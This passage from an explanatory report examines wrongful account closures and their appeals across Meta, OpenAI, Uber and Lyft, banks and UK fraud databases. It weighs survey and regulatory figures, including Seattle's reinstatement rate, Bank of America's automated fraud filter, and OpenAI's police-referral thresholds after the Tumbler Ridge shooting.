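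It is also unclear how much of the appeal process Meta has automated. Constantin reports that Meta announced in March that AI would make more decisions about accounts and appeals, and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. But daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*, a summary of TechCrunch's coverage of the announcement, reports that human experts would still oversee appeals against account closures. Notebookcheck also reports that Meta says humans handle these decisions. "Oversee" could mean anything from reading each appeal to checking the system's overall results. The difference matters to a wrongly banned user because an AI reviewer may rely on the same signals as the original system.

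### Missed threats on Instagram

The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time in June 2026. Its decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), reports that more than 750 public comments met the terms for submission, largely from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they had been falsely accused of posting child sexual exploitation material. The number of comments is a sign of serious grievances, but it does not measure how often Meta bans users by mistake.

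In this case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images with a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It removed a different post after its first internal review and identified the threats only in the second. The board upheld the ban but was seriously concerned about the delay. Personal contacts helped the journalist get the account closed, much as publicity helped Noah and Rodney recover their own accounts.

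Meta's penalties also left a large gap between a minor restriction and a ban. Meta had restricted the account 10 times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only prevented live broadcasts. Facebook can temporarily suspend repeat offenders, but Instagram does not use that penalty. The board suggested time-limited suspensions for some serious violations with mitigating factors. It also called for detailed public figures on account closures, and for social media companies to share information about accounts that make credible threats of serious violence. Sharing this information could stop abusers from moving to another platform, as this user had done, but it would also spread any mistake to every company that received the warning.

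### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

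O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which it required for a referral. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account only after the shooter's name became public.

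In a table of bans and appeals, the first account would count as a success because OpenAI flagged an abusive user and closed the account. The misses were in the referral decision and the detection of the second account. A ban does little to stop a violent person if they can open another account and nobody outside the company learns of the danger. It can even leave the company knowing less about what that person does next.

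People disagree about how OpenAI reached its decision. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that the company confirmed staff had considered a referral. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that has called on OpenAI to disclose what it knew, cites reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked those recommendations, but the company denies this, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that the province also sued in September. If the allegations are true, the managers who overruled the reviewers were more at fault than the reviewers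 or the software.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider telling the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. According to the letter, OpenAI worked with experts on these criteria "several months ago", so it had apparently begun the change before the shooting. After meeting Canadian ministers, the company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

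The looser criteria will also expose more harmless people to police attention. Edelson notes OpenAI's earlier concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. Suppose that 10,000 accounts a year raise concerns about violence and five belong to people planning an attack. If OpenAI refers four of the five and 5% of the others, the police would investigate about 500 harmless people to reach four dangerous ones, or about 125 for each. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting. The case for making these referrals is weaker if the police can rarely prevent attacks or if their visits do serious harm.

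To judge the trade-off, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI refers to the police and how often the police find a genuine threat. O'Leary promised in the letter to be transparent about referrals, but OpenAI's main transparency page doesn't include the number of referrals. It lists 28 "emergency requests" for the first half of 2026, but those are requests from governments to OpenAI, not OpenAI's warnings to the police.

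## Surveys and official records of deactivated gig workers

When Uber or Lyft closes a driver's account by mistake, the driver loses income. Outsiders know little about how often this happens. Capital & Main's *Striking Back* reports that neither company would give the publication recent deactivation figures. So most of the evidence comes from surveys by groups that campaign for drivers and from records that a few cities collect.

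### What gets a driver deactivated

*FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes three common causes of deactivation: concerns about passenger and vehicle safety, problems with background checks or documents, and failures of account verification, such as a suspected duplicate account. Uber and Lyft learn of these problems from passengers, their own monitoring software, and background-check firms such as Checkr and HireRight. The driver may find out through an in-app pop-up, text message or email.

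The most detailed breakdown comes from Seattle, which in July 2021 became the first American city to let drivers formally challenge a deactivation. The city funded a Driver Resolution Center to represent them, run by the Drivers Union, a group affiliated with the Teamsters. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* lists the causes for the 479 drivers it represented in the first six months:

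| Cause | Share of drivers |
|---|---|
| Background check | 27.4% |
| Customer complaint | 27.4% |
| Document problem | 18.2% |
| Breach of terms or community guidelines | 11.1% |
| Star rating | 5.6% |
| Alleged fraud | 0.6% |
| Safety violation, sexual assault or duplicate account | 0.8% |
| Other | 9.0% |

The table covers only drivers the union represented. The pandemic made document problems more common because the county's permit office almost stopped working for four months. The table has no separate line for failed face checks, in which software compares a driver's selfie with the photo on file.

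Low ratings caused few of these deactivations. Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023), a survey of California drivers, reports that drivers risk deactivation when their average rating falls to about 4.6 stars out of 5. A driver would have that average if one passenger in ten gave one star and everyone else gave five. But the deactivated drivers in the survey averaged about 4.8 on both apps. Of the drivers who could identify a reason, 42% said the company had cited a customer complaint, and 10% said it had cited a low rating.

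A long and excellent record gives limited protection against complaints, because every trip is another chance to receive one. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* describes Saif Aizah, whom Uber deactivated after more than 12,000 trips. If one passenger in 10,000 made a false accusation serious enough to close an account, a driver with 12,000 trips would have about a 70% chance of having faced at least one. But thousands of satisfied passengers do not prove that a driver never assaulted anyone, so a company cannot dismiss a serious complaint because the driver has a high rating.

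Both companies say that people investigate these complaints. Lyft told Wishnia that its safety team contacts the complainant and any witnesses, checks messages and route data, and has a different team member handle any appeal. Since June 2025, Uber has notified drivers when a passenger complains and given them a form to tell their side. The notice might give the date and the type of behaviour alleged, but Uber withholds details that could identify the passenger. This protects passengers from retaliation but makes it hard for a driver who carried 20 people that day to answer a false accusation.

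It is less clear how much software contributes to each decision. In *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026), Chicago-area driver Aiesha Knowles says Uber twice rejected her genuine temporary driving licence as fake, and that support staff told her an AI system had flagged it. Uber replied that a human reviewer had made the mistake, that some of its reviews incorporate AI, and that people carry out all its fraud reviews. Both accounts could be accurate if software flagged the licence and a person confirmed the flag. In that case, the reviewer failed to correct the software's mistake, much as participants in the University of Washington's hiring experiment followed a biased AI's recommendations.

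### Who answers the surveys

Rideshare Drivers United, an organisation of drivers, worked with the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reports that another civil rights group, the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund (AALDEF), analysed questionnaires from New York. *Driven Out By AI*, by the Action Center on Race and the Economy, includes a national survey. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) covers delivery workers and shoppers as well as drivers in Texas. The Strategic Organizing Center (2023), a coalition of unions, published a survey of current drivers, and WageIndicator summarises the results.

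| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rideshare Drivers United, California | 810 current and former drivers | 66% deactivated at some point, temporarily or permanently |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 900 current drivers | 40% deactivated in the previous year |
| Human Rights Watch, Texas | 127 platform workers | 40 people (31%) deactivated at least once; nearly half of them later cleared |
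| AALDEF, New York | 341 deactivated drivers | No prior notice for 70% of those deactivated by Uber and 76% of those deactivated by Lyft |
| Action Center on Race and the Economy, United States | 727 drivers deactivated in the past five years | An appeals process that added to drivers' financial and emotional distress |

The New York and national surveys cannot show how common deactivation is, because everyone in them had been deactivated. The California survey also included drivers who had not been deactivated, but Rideshare Drivers United recruited respondents through community groups, Facebook advertisements, and its own members and their networks. The group acknowledges that deactivated drivers may have been more inclined to answer. Even if only 40% of California's drivers had ever been deactivated, a survey in which they were about three times as likely as others to take part would produce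 a figure of 66%.

Uber gives a far lower figure for New York City, where it says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its drivers in the first half of 2025. Different definitions could explain most of the gap. The California figure covers a driver's entire career and includes short suspensions, such as one driver's 36-hour lockout after an angry passenger accused him of driving under the influence. A rate of 2% every six months would also add up to about 18% over five years, so permanent deactivation could be a serious risk over a driver's career even if it is rare in any six-month period.

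In the California survey, 69% of drivers of colour and 57% of white drivers reported having been deactivated. The groups had roughly 550 and 200 people, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Recruitment is a more plausible explanation, since community groups helped to reach Chinese- and Arabic-speaking drivers, who may have answered because they had something to report. The percentages also do not adjust for working hours, and drivers who work longer meet more passengers and have more chances to receive a complaint. Customer prejudice is also a plausible cause. Half of the drivers who reported racial discrimination from customers said that the customer had then filed a complaint against them. The experiment with star ratings showed that the design of a rating system can limit the damage from such bias.

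Language made a bigger difference than race. Among drivers who spoke no English, 86% had been deactivated, compared with 78% of those with limited English and 61% of fluent speakers. Passengers may complain more often about drivers they cannot talk to, and drivers may misread a document request or a warning written in English. A platform could cheaply reduce these misreadings by sending notices in the driver's own language.

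Human Rights Watch takes the number of people later cleared as a sign of a high error rate. "Cleared of wrongdoing" is better evidence of a mistake than "reactivated", since a company can let a guilty driver return after a suspension. But the figure comes from fewer than 20 people's own accounts. The survey may also have missed many permanently banned workers, since they are harder to find than people still working. If so, the share cleared would be too high. Human Rights Watch says the results do not generalise to other workers.

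These samples are better evidence of how companies treat people than of how many people they deactivate. More than two-thirds of the New York respondents, well over 200 people, said they lost access without notice. Of those Uber deactivated over alleged complaints, 42% said they never learned when the incident supposedly happened. In California, 30% of deactivated drivers said they received no explanation. Uber's principles call for specific and transparent reasons, except where giving them would put other users at risk. That exception may cover some of these cases, but it seems unlikely to cover a deactivation over an expired document.

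Drivers also have little way of knowing whether software or a person made the decision. *Driven Out By AI* attributes deactivations to AI-driven processes, and its publisher helped launch a campaign for fairer appeals. A human reviewer could have made the decision even when a driver reasonably suspects AI after getting an automated message and then a chatbot.

### Seattle's 80% reinstatement figure

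A widely repeated statistic suggests that most contested deactivations are mistakes. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues write in their introduction that platforms in Washington State overturn 80% of deactivations "upon appeal", but later they limit the figure to drivers who "qualified for representation". Their source is *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), which studied Seattle's resolution centre through a survey of 134 drivers, focus groups with 16 and an analysis of about 1,400 cases. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues also date the figure to July 2021 through December 2023, which cannot be right because the report was published in the summer of 2023 and covers only the period up to January 31, 2023.

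Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*, also makes the narrower claim that about 80% of drivers who received help from the Drivers Union through the centre got their accounts back. The union promoted the result in the same terms in its own *UW study* (2023). These accounts don't support applying that rate to every driver in the state who appeals.

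The official counts also suggest that the 80% success rate covers only some of the centre's cases. The Drivers Union reported 140 reactivations in 2021, and the Seattle Office of Labor Standards reported 386 in 2022. Together, these 526 reactivations are about 37% of the 1,420 cases in the study, while 80% would be 1,136. The counts leave out January 2023 and any case settled later, so 37% is probably too low. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the 1,420 drivers never qualified for representation or were still waiting for a result.

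Reinstatement does not prove that the original decision was wrong. According to Yoon-Hendricks, more than half of the deactivations the centre handled were for "minor" issues, such as an expired for-hire licence, a scanned copy sent instead of an original, or a false finding in an automated background check. Deactivating a driver over a false finding is clearly an error, but doing so over an expired licence is not, even if the driver renews it and returns to work. Uber says regulations force it to restrict drivers whose documents are out of order. About 44% of drivers had lost access over passenger or vehicle safety, and reinstatement in those cases is stronger evidence of a mistake.

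The delays are harder to defend. Drivers who were reinstated waited a median of 111 days. Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber for nearly ten years when, he says, two drunk passengers attacked him after one of them vomited in his car. Police dropped the case and found him not at fault. Uber had already deactivated him, and it took at least ten months to restore his account. A company may need to suspend a driver while it investigates such an incident, but Abdella could not get a reply for most of that time.

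The cases also offer different evidence on race from the California survey. Schwartz and colleagues found that Seattle companies had deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but that drivers of colour were more likely to get their accounts back. They concluded that the companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. That would mean deactivation had lower precision for those drivers. Alternatively, the union's help may have made more difference to them. The union worked in 14 languages, and a driver who spoke little English might need help to win a case that a fluent speaker could win alone.

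Lyft called the study's method flawed because it covered only the centre's cases and left out drivers who asked the company directly for a review. This is a fair objection to using the 80% as a general error rate. A driver who can quickly clear up a document problem through customer support does not need a union lawyer, so the centre probably saw slower, harder cases than the companies' own staff did. But the objection does not explain why so many of the centre's cases ended in the driver's favour once someone pursued them.

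Later figures from Washington will be even less informative about fraud flags. Drivers cannot appeal deactivations over alleged knowing fraud, assault or harassment under the state's current process, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. Seattle may provide better data. A guide from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025) explains how app companies must report deactivations, reinstatements and the results of challenges. Researchers could use those totals to calculate reinstatements as a share of all deactivations, including those of workers who never sought help.

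### Chicago's growing share of fraud allegations

Chicago collects records of every deactivation that companies register with the city. The Chicago Gig Alliance, a drivers' group, counted 4,000 permanent deactivations in 2022, according to Capital & Main. Knowles and Green reviewed more recent filings and found that alleged fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20% of deactivations in 2024, almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% in early 2026.

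The number of fraud allegations has probably grown. Fraud's share would also rise if other kinds of deactivation became rarer, but those would have had to fall by nearly two-thirds to explain the whole increase. More people may be submitting forged documents. The companies may instead have tightened their checks, and the extra flags could include many honest drivers, or they may have started to classify ordinary document problems as fraud. The city's data do not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones, so they fit any of these explanations. Uber did not comment on the figures, and Lyft had not responded when Knowles and Green published their report.

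An honest mistake can easily be classified as fraud. The Drivers Union describes a couple from Gambia who bought a new car for $50,000 so they could take turns driving. One of the ride companies deactivated the account for "fraudulent documents" because the mechanic who inspected the car had written its model year as 2021 instead of 2022. The couple sent a corrected form and explained the error, but the company rejected their appeal and called its decision final. Comparing two documents can reveal a discrepancy, as Michigan's computer could with earnings records, but it can't show whether the discrepancy came from forgery or carelessness.

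The Chicago Gig Alliance says insurance cards cause the most disputes of this kind. These disputes should also be among the easiest to settle, because the company could ask the insurer whether the policy exists rather than rely on the image that raised the suspicion. Aiesha Knowles asked to show her licence in person, but Uber told her she could appeal only electronically. Uber reactivated her account within days of hearing from the television station.

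### Two New York figures that seem to conflict

In New York, AALDEF and the Independent Drivers Guild published appeal figures that seem to conflict. In AALDEF's analysis, 95% of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still deactivated, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. That leaves about eight successful appeals at Uber and two at Lyft. The guild, which helps drivers challenge deactivations, replied that it had got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in the previous year, or 90% of the cases it opened.

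Both sides had a stake in the argument. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which collected AALDEF's questionnaires, had helped draft a city bill against unjustified deactivations, which the guild opposed. According to Documented's *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations* (2025), the guild has received significant funding from Uber, though neither has disclosed how much. The guild suggested that the survey's organisers had been victims of "some kind of fraud", and the alliance called the guild a company union. Lyft said the survey did not represent New York drivers on its platform. None of these remarks shows that either number is false.

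The alliance and the guild counted different people. A survey of deactivated drivers will mostly reach those who are still locked out, since someone who returned to work after a week has less reason to respond. If the alliance had recruited only drivers without access, almost every appeal in its survey would have failed, even if Uber reversed most of its decisions. The guild counted the cases it had opened, which excludes drivers who contacted Uber on their own and those the guild declined to help.

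The guild's figures could account for all the unsuccessful appeals AALDEF found. If 4,000 reinstatements are 90% of the guild's cases, it opened about 4,440 cases and lost about 440 of them in a single year. AALDEF found about 146 unsuccessful appeals to Uber, which may have built up over several years and included appeals made without the guild.

The guild's overall success rate also depends on its mix of cases. A guild spokesperson told Wishnia that Uber and Lyft often "permanently" deactivate drivers for late vehicle inspections or missing licence paperwork, then let them return once they fix the problem. The guild said false accusations by passengers are harder to deal with. If the guild had won 98% of 4,000 paperwork cases and 18% of 440 complaint cases, it would have about 4,000 wins and an overall success rate of 90%, although more than four in five drivers accused by a passenger would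 have lost. In AALDEF's survey, about 37% of drivers deactivated by Uber said the reason was an alleged complaint.

Uber's figure supports the idea that much of the guild's total consists of paperwork or old cases. New York has roughly 80,000 active drivers, so a permanent deactivation rate below 2% in six months means fewer than 1,600 people, or 3,200 a year at the same pace. The guild's 4,000 reinstatements exceed that. Uber said it could not confirm the 4,000 and that the guild also submits cases more than a year old. Some reinstated drivers may also have had temporary restrictions that Uber does not count as permanent deactivations.

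So neither 5% nor 90% is a good estimate of an accused driver's chances on appeal. The most useful missing number is the success rate among all drivers who appealed over passenger complaints, by any route. Some drivers in the California survey said that companies had refused their dashcam footage, while the guild says such footage can disprove a false accusation. An appeal is much more useful to an innocent driver if the reviewer agrees to watch the video.

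The California survey also found a low success rate, but as a share of all deactivated Uber drivers, many of whom never appealed. Of these deactivated drivers, 10% appealed successfully, 9% appealed and heard nothing, and 9% got a reply but felt that Uber had not seriously considered their case. Another 40% said they had not received enough information on how to appeal. Among the three groups who appealed, about 36% succeeded. The real overturn rate would be lower if other drivers lost appeals that they thought Uber had taken seriously. Wallace (2026), in *USA*, reports that Rideshare Drivers United has since sued Uber over its appeals process.

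### What drivers lose and how a union calculates it

Driving for the apps was the main source of income for 81% of the California respondents and 95% of the New York ones, and 88% of the New Yorkers had bought a car for the work. In California, 86% of deactivated drivers reported some hardship as a result, 18% said they had lost their car, and 12% their home. Casual drivers may have been less inclined to answer, so these percentages probably overstate the harm to a typical driver. Aizah, who could still drive for Lyft, said he had lost more than half his income, could not pay his $2,600 rent and was filing for bankruptcy.

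Lyft argues that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business, so it has a reason to avoid them. That incentive is real but weak, because Lyft loses little when it wrongly removes a driver if another is nearby, whereas the driver may lose most of a household's income. The same mismatch in losses made the operator too strict in the earlier example of fraud thresholds.

Washington's rules have pushed some of that cost back onto the companies. Seattle set a formula for compensating drivers after an unwarranted deactivation, and the union's lawyers still use it:

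lost earnings = (earnings in the 12 weeks before deactivation ÷ 84) × days deactivated

The driver can also claim 12% interest. A driver who earned $12,600 in those 12 weeks averaged $150 a day, so a 111-day lockout would produce a claim of $16,650 before interest. If the company doesn't provide the driver's earnings and doesn't accept the union's evidence, Seattle's rules set the rate at $200 a day, which would raise the claim to $22,200.

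The formula is simple enough to settle disputes, but it only approximates the loss. It uses what the app paid, without subtracting the fuel the driver didn't buy or the money they earned on another app while deactivated. It leaves out losses such as a repossessed car or an eviction, which can cost more than the missing wages. If a driver was ill for part of the 12 weeks, the lower average reduces the entire claim.

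Actual payments have been much smaller than in these examples. The union told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that it had helped reactivate more than 1,400 drivers and won them about $3.5 million, an average of $2,500 each. That is less than 17 days' pay for the driver in the example. Many of these drivers may have had short lockouts or no right to compensation, and some may have accepted less money to return to work sooner. The average suggests that reactivation was worth more than the payment to most of them.

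Before the researchers built their tool, also called FareShare, the union's staff spent up to 25 minutes photographing a driver's earnings screens. Lawyers or paralegals then spent two or three hours copying the numbers into a spreadsheet and calculating the interest. FareShare retrieves the driver's trip and pay records through Argyle, a company that connects to gig workers' accounts. A lawyer enters the deactivation date and gets a report in about two minutes.

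During a three-month trial from the end of December 2024, 122 users connected 178 Uber and Lyft accounts. Data failed to arrive from 35 of the accounts, mostly Uber ones. Security emails from Uber about a sign-in from the wrong city frightened some drivers, who feared that using the tool would get them locked out again. Staff kept taking screenshots as a backup, so the tool saved less time in the trial than it could in principle. The researchers measured time and errors, but not whether drivers won more cases or received more money.

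The records were useful for more than calculating pay. In one case, a company had left out a trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the lawyers used the trip's latitude and longitude to show that it had taken place. Without such records, drivers have to rely on the company's version of their work history. This is especially difficult for drivers who are completely locked out of the app, because they may be unable to see their past earnings. The union said that companies did provide their own statements in disputed cases, but only late in arbitration.

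## Complaints, enforcement cases and shared fraud records in finance

Unlike a driver who loses an Uber account, someone whose bank account is frozen can lose access to the money in it and be unable to pay rent, receive wages or hire a lawyer to fight the freeze. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn says Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it, and 18 months later he was suing to get the money back. This is only one side of the lawsuit, and the bank may have had grounds that Horn doesn't know about, since precious metals are easy to resell and therefore attractive to money launderers.

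British financial firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2024/25, about ten times the 45,091 they ended in 2016/17, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) by their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The totals are not broken down by whether the customers had done anything wrong. The increase could be due to criminals opening more accounts, firms becoming stricter, or a change in which firms have to report.

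### Why financial firms act on weak suspicion

Financial firms often have to pay for fraud they fail to stop. Since October 2024, British firms have had to refund most customers tricked by scammers into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The sender's and recipient's firms normally split the cost of refunds. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2025), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, describes the rule as putting the onus on the firms. The consumer group Which? cites an industry figure that firms reimbursed 89% of eligible losses up to December 2025.

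Suppose a customer wants to transfer £5,000, and the customer's bank and the recipient's bank would each have to refund £2,500 if the payment turned out to be a scam. Wrongly blocking it would cost the customer's bank £25 in staff time and lost business, and the customer £225 in trouble and delay. By the threshold formula, the customer's bank saves money by blocking any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being a scam (25 ÷ 2,525). If everyone's losses count, the threshold is about 5% (250 ÷ 5,250). The refund rule therefore makes the bank too strict in this example. But if the victim bore the whole loss, the bank would have no financial reason to block any payment.

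Regulators add to the pressure on banks, which can be fined for weak controls but usually risk only a complaint when they close an honest person's account. Financial Planning Today's *FCA issues more investment fraud warnings despite crime crackdown* mentions a £42 million fine on Barclays for failures in its controls against money laundering.

American banks must also send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains that banks were expected to drop customers named in many reports, and that some customers may have lost access to banking as a result. As in the feedback loops described earlier, a few weak suspicions could add up to a closure without anyone establishing that the customer broke the law, because a report requires only suspicion.

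The law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity, and banks have often been unsure what else they may say. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, explains that the secrecy covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the facts behind it. A bank may tell a customer that suspected fraud led to a freeze, discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions, and ask where the money came from.

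So secrecy about these reports doesn't justify giving customers no explanation at all. But the statement still allows banks to do that, and Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should make explanations mandatory. A launderer could learn from a very specific explanation which payment to disguise next time. A bank could reduce that risk by naming the documents that would resolve its concern, such as an invoice or proof of identity, without describing the rule that triggered it.

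### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 states, including California and Michigan. Both benefit claims and crime surged during the pandemic. *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes thieves who stole from eligible cardholders, and other criminals who applied for benefits and then falsely reported thefts from their own cards to get more money. The bank therefore had good reason to doubt some reports of unauthorised transactions.

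The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) describes how the bank changed its handling of fraud reports. Until late September 2020, an investigation could include comparing the location of a disputed transaction with the customer's home or habits, checking cash machine footage, and contacting the customer. The bank then introduced an automated "Fraud Filter" with three indicators, which the order does not name. If a report matched any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to their remaining benefits, and the bank would not accept new benefit payments into the frozen account.

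Rejecting a report on a single match makes false positives much more likely. Suppose each of the three indicators wrongly matches 5% of honest reports, independently of the others. The filter would then reject about 14% of honest reports (1 − 0.95³). Requiring two matches would reduce that to about 0.7%, but the filter would also miss more fraud. The CFPB found that the bank knew or should have known that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume.

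| Date | What the bank did |
|---|---|
| September 28, 2020 | Started using the filter in all its state programmes |
| Late September or early October 2020 | Ran the filter on more than 11,000 Californian reports it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back |
| October 4 to December 2, 2020 | Failed to freeze flagged accounts as it had intended |
| About December 17, 2020 | Froze most of the accounts it had missed |
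| March 18, 2021 | Replaced freezes with blocks, which customers could lift by verifying their identity with the bank |
| June 8, 2021 | Stopped rejecting reports on the filter's results alone |

Californians found it especially hard to undo a freeze. The bank's denial notices didn't mention the freeze, and some customers never received any notice of it. To regain access, most had to verify their identity again through the state's employment department, but the bank had not told the department about the filter. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. Some of the bank's call-centre agents wrongly told customers that the state had ordered the freeze.

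Until March 2021, the bank made an exception only for people whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a legal aid group, a lawyer or the media. Outside attention also got results for suspended accounts at Anthropic and Google when the ordinary process did not.

The CFPB counted about 188,000 rejected reports from customers whose reports the filter had wrongly rejected at least once. It did not publish the total number of rejections, so outsiders cannot calculate the filter's precision. People went without benefits for weeks or months, and some missed phone and utility payments or faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. The CFPB put the direct and consequential harm at hundreds of millions of dollars.

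In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The OCC (2022) also found failings in its risk management and internal controls. The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. It had to compensate customers for the wrongly rejected reports and for the harm caused by losing access. Customers whose losses exceeded the standard payment could submit evidence to an independent administrator.

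The CFPB classed the freezes in California as an unfair practice because they caused substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Its order bars the bank from rejecting a report or freezing an account solely because of an automated filter, but this ban covers only unemployment benefit cards. The bank must consider all relevant information and let California cardholders verify their identity directly with it, including at a branch.

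Identity checks would have released many honest people sooner, and the bank's switch to them in March 2021 shows that it could have offered them earlier. The checks might catch a criminal who obtained benefits in another person's name, but they would not catch a genuine claimant who lied about a withdrawal. For that, the bank needed evidence about the transaction, such as the camera footage it had stopped using for flagged reports.

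### Financial apps and the limits of complaint counts

Regulators have penalised financial apps for how they handle closed accounts and for letting fraud through. In May 2024 the CFPB ordered Chime, an app that offers bank accounts through partner banks, to pay a $3.25 million penalty and at least $1.3 million to customers because it had taken too long to return the balances of closed accounts. The case did not settle whether Chime had closed the right accounts, but a slow refund harms an honest customer even when the company had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

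In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Block, which operates the payment service Cash App, to pay up to $120 million to users and a $55 million penalty. The main charge was that Block had protected users poorly against fraud and failed to investigate their reports properly. A company in Block's position can reduce its legal risk by investigating more carefully, but blocking more people also reduces that risk and costs less.

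Complaints help regulators find such problems, but they don't measure how common wrongful closures are, because fraudsters also complain and honest customers may not. The counts also change for reasons unrelated to how companies behave. Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review* reports that the OCC updated its complaint website to make unlawful account closures easier to report, which could produce more complaints even if closures stayed the same. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Quarterly complaints data Q3 2025/26* shows that new complaints about all financial products fell by 31% in a year, from 68,400 to 47,300, but this doesn't by itself show that firms treated customers more fairly.

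### Cifas markers in the United Kingdom

Banks also use shared fraud records to warn other companies about people they suspect. These records are the closest existing model for a trust score that follows a person from one service to another. The non-profit Cifas runs the largest in Britain, the National Fraud Database. Cifas has nearly 800 members, including most banks, along with phone companies, retailers and insurers. An entry, commonly called a Cifas marker, gives a category and a reason rather than a numerical score.

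Members must contribute their own cases in order to search everyone else's. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* sets four conditions for filing one:

- The member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime.
- The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
- The person's conduct fits one of the database's case types.
- The member has refused, withdrawn or terminated a product because of fraud. It can skip this step if it is obliged to provide the product or the person has already received its full benefit.

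A member must file a marker against everyone involved who meets this standard. In response to a complaint about the retailer Freemans, the Financial Ombudsman Service wrote that a member can't file a marker on "mere suspicion". In response to one about Halifax, it noted that a marker requires neither proof of fraud nor a criminal conviction.

Banks seem to close many accounts on weaker evidence than this. According to Financial Planning Today, 35 firms removed 222,173 customers in a year as money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts, sometimes without realising it. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports just over 106,000 cases in 2025 of account holders misusing their accounts in any way. The comparison is rough because the periods may differ and a case can name several people, but it suggests that many suspected mules lost an account without getting a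 marker. A strict standard for sharing suspicions can protect people even when banks need little evidence to close an account.

Cifas recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025. About 72% involved identity fraud or account takeover, in which the person named is typically the victim. In the other roughly 124,000 cases, a member suspected the customer or applicant. Members must record innocent parties to protect them, and must distinguish them clearly from suspects.

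A marker can last for six years. The Ombudsman Association's *Awareness raising for the Financial Ombudsman Service* warns students that it can block access to banking, credit and jobs. Young people are at particular risk. According to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), members filed more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, and 17% of them involved people under 21. Someone who gets a marker at 20 may still have it at 26, when many people look for a first permanent job or a home. Cifas tells members to interpret the data proportionately, so a marker need not lead to refusal, but a cautious bank can easily refuse an applicant because of it.

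A single application can lead to a marker. In one case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, a car finance company filed a marker against a man after receiving an application in his name with altered bank statements. Anyone can request their Cifas file for free, and Cifas must reply within a month of receiving a complete request. The file shows which organisation filed the marker, when and why, which is much more than most people learn when an online platform bans them.

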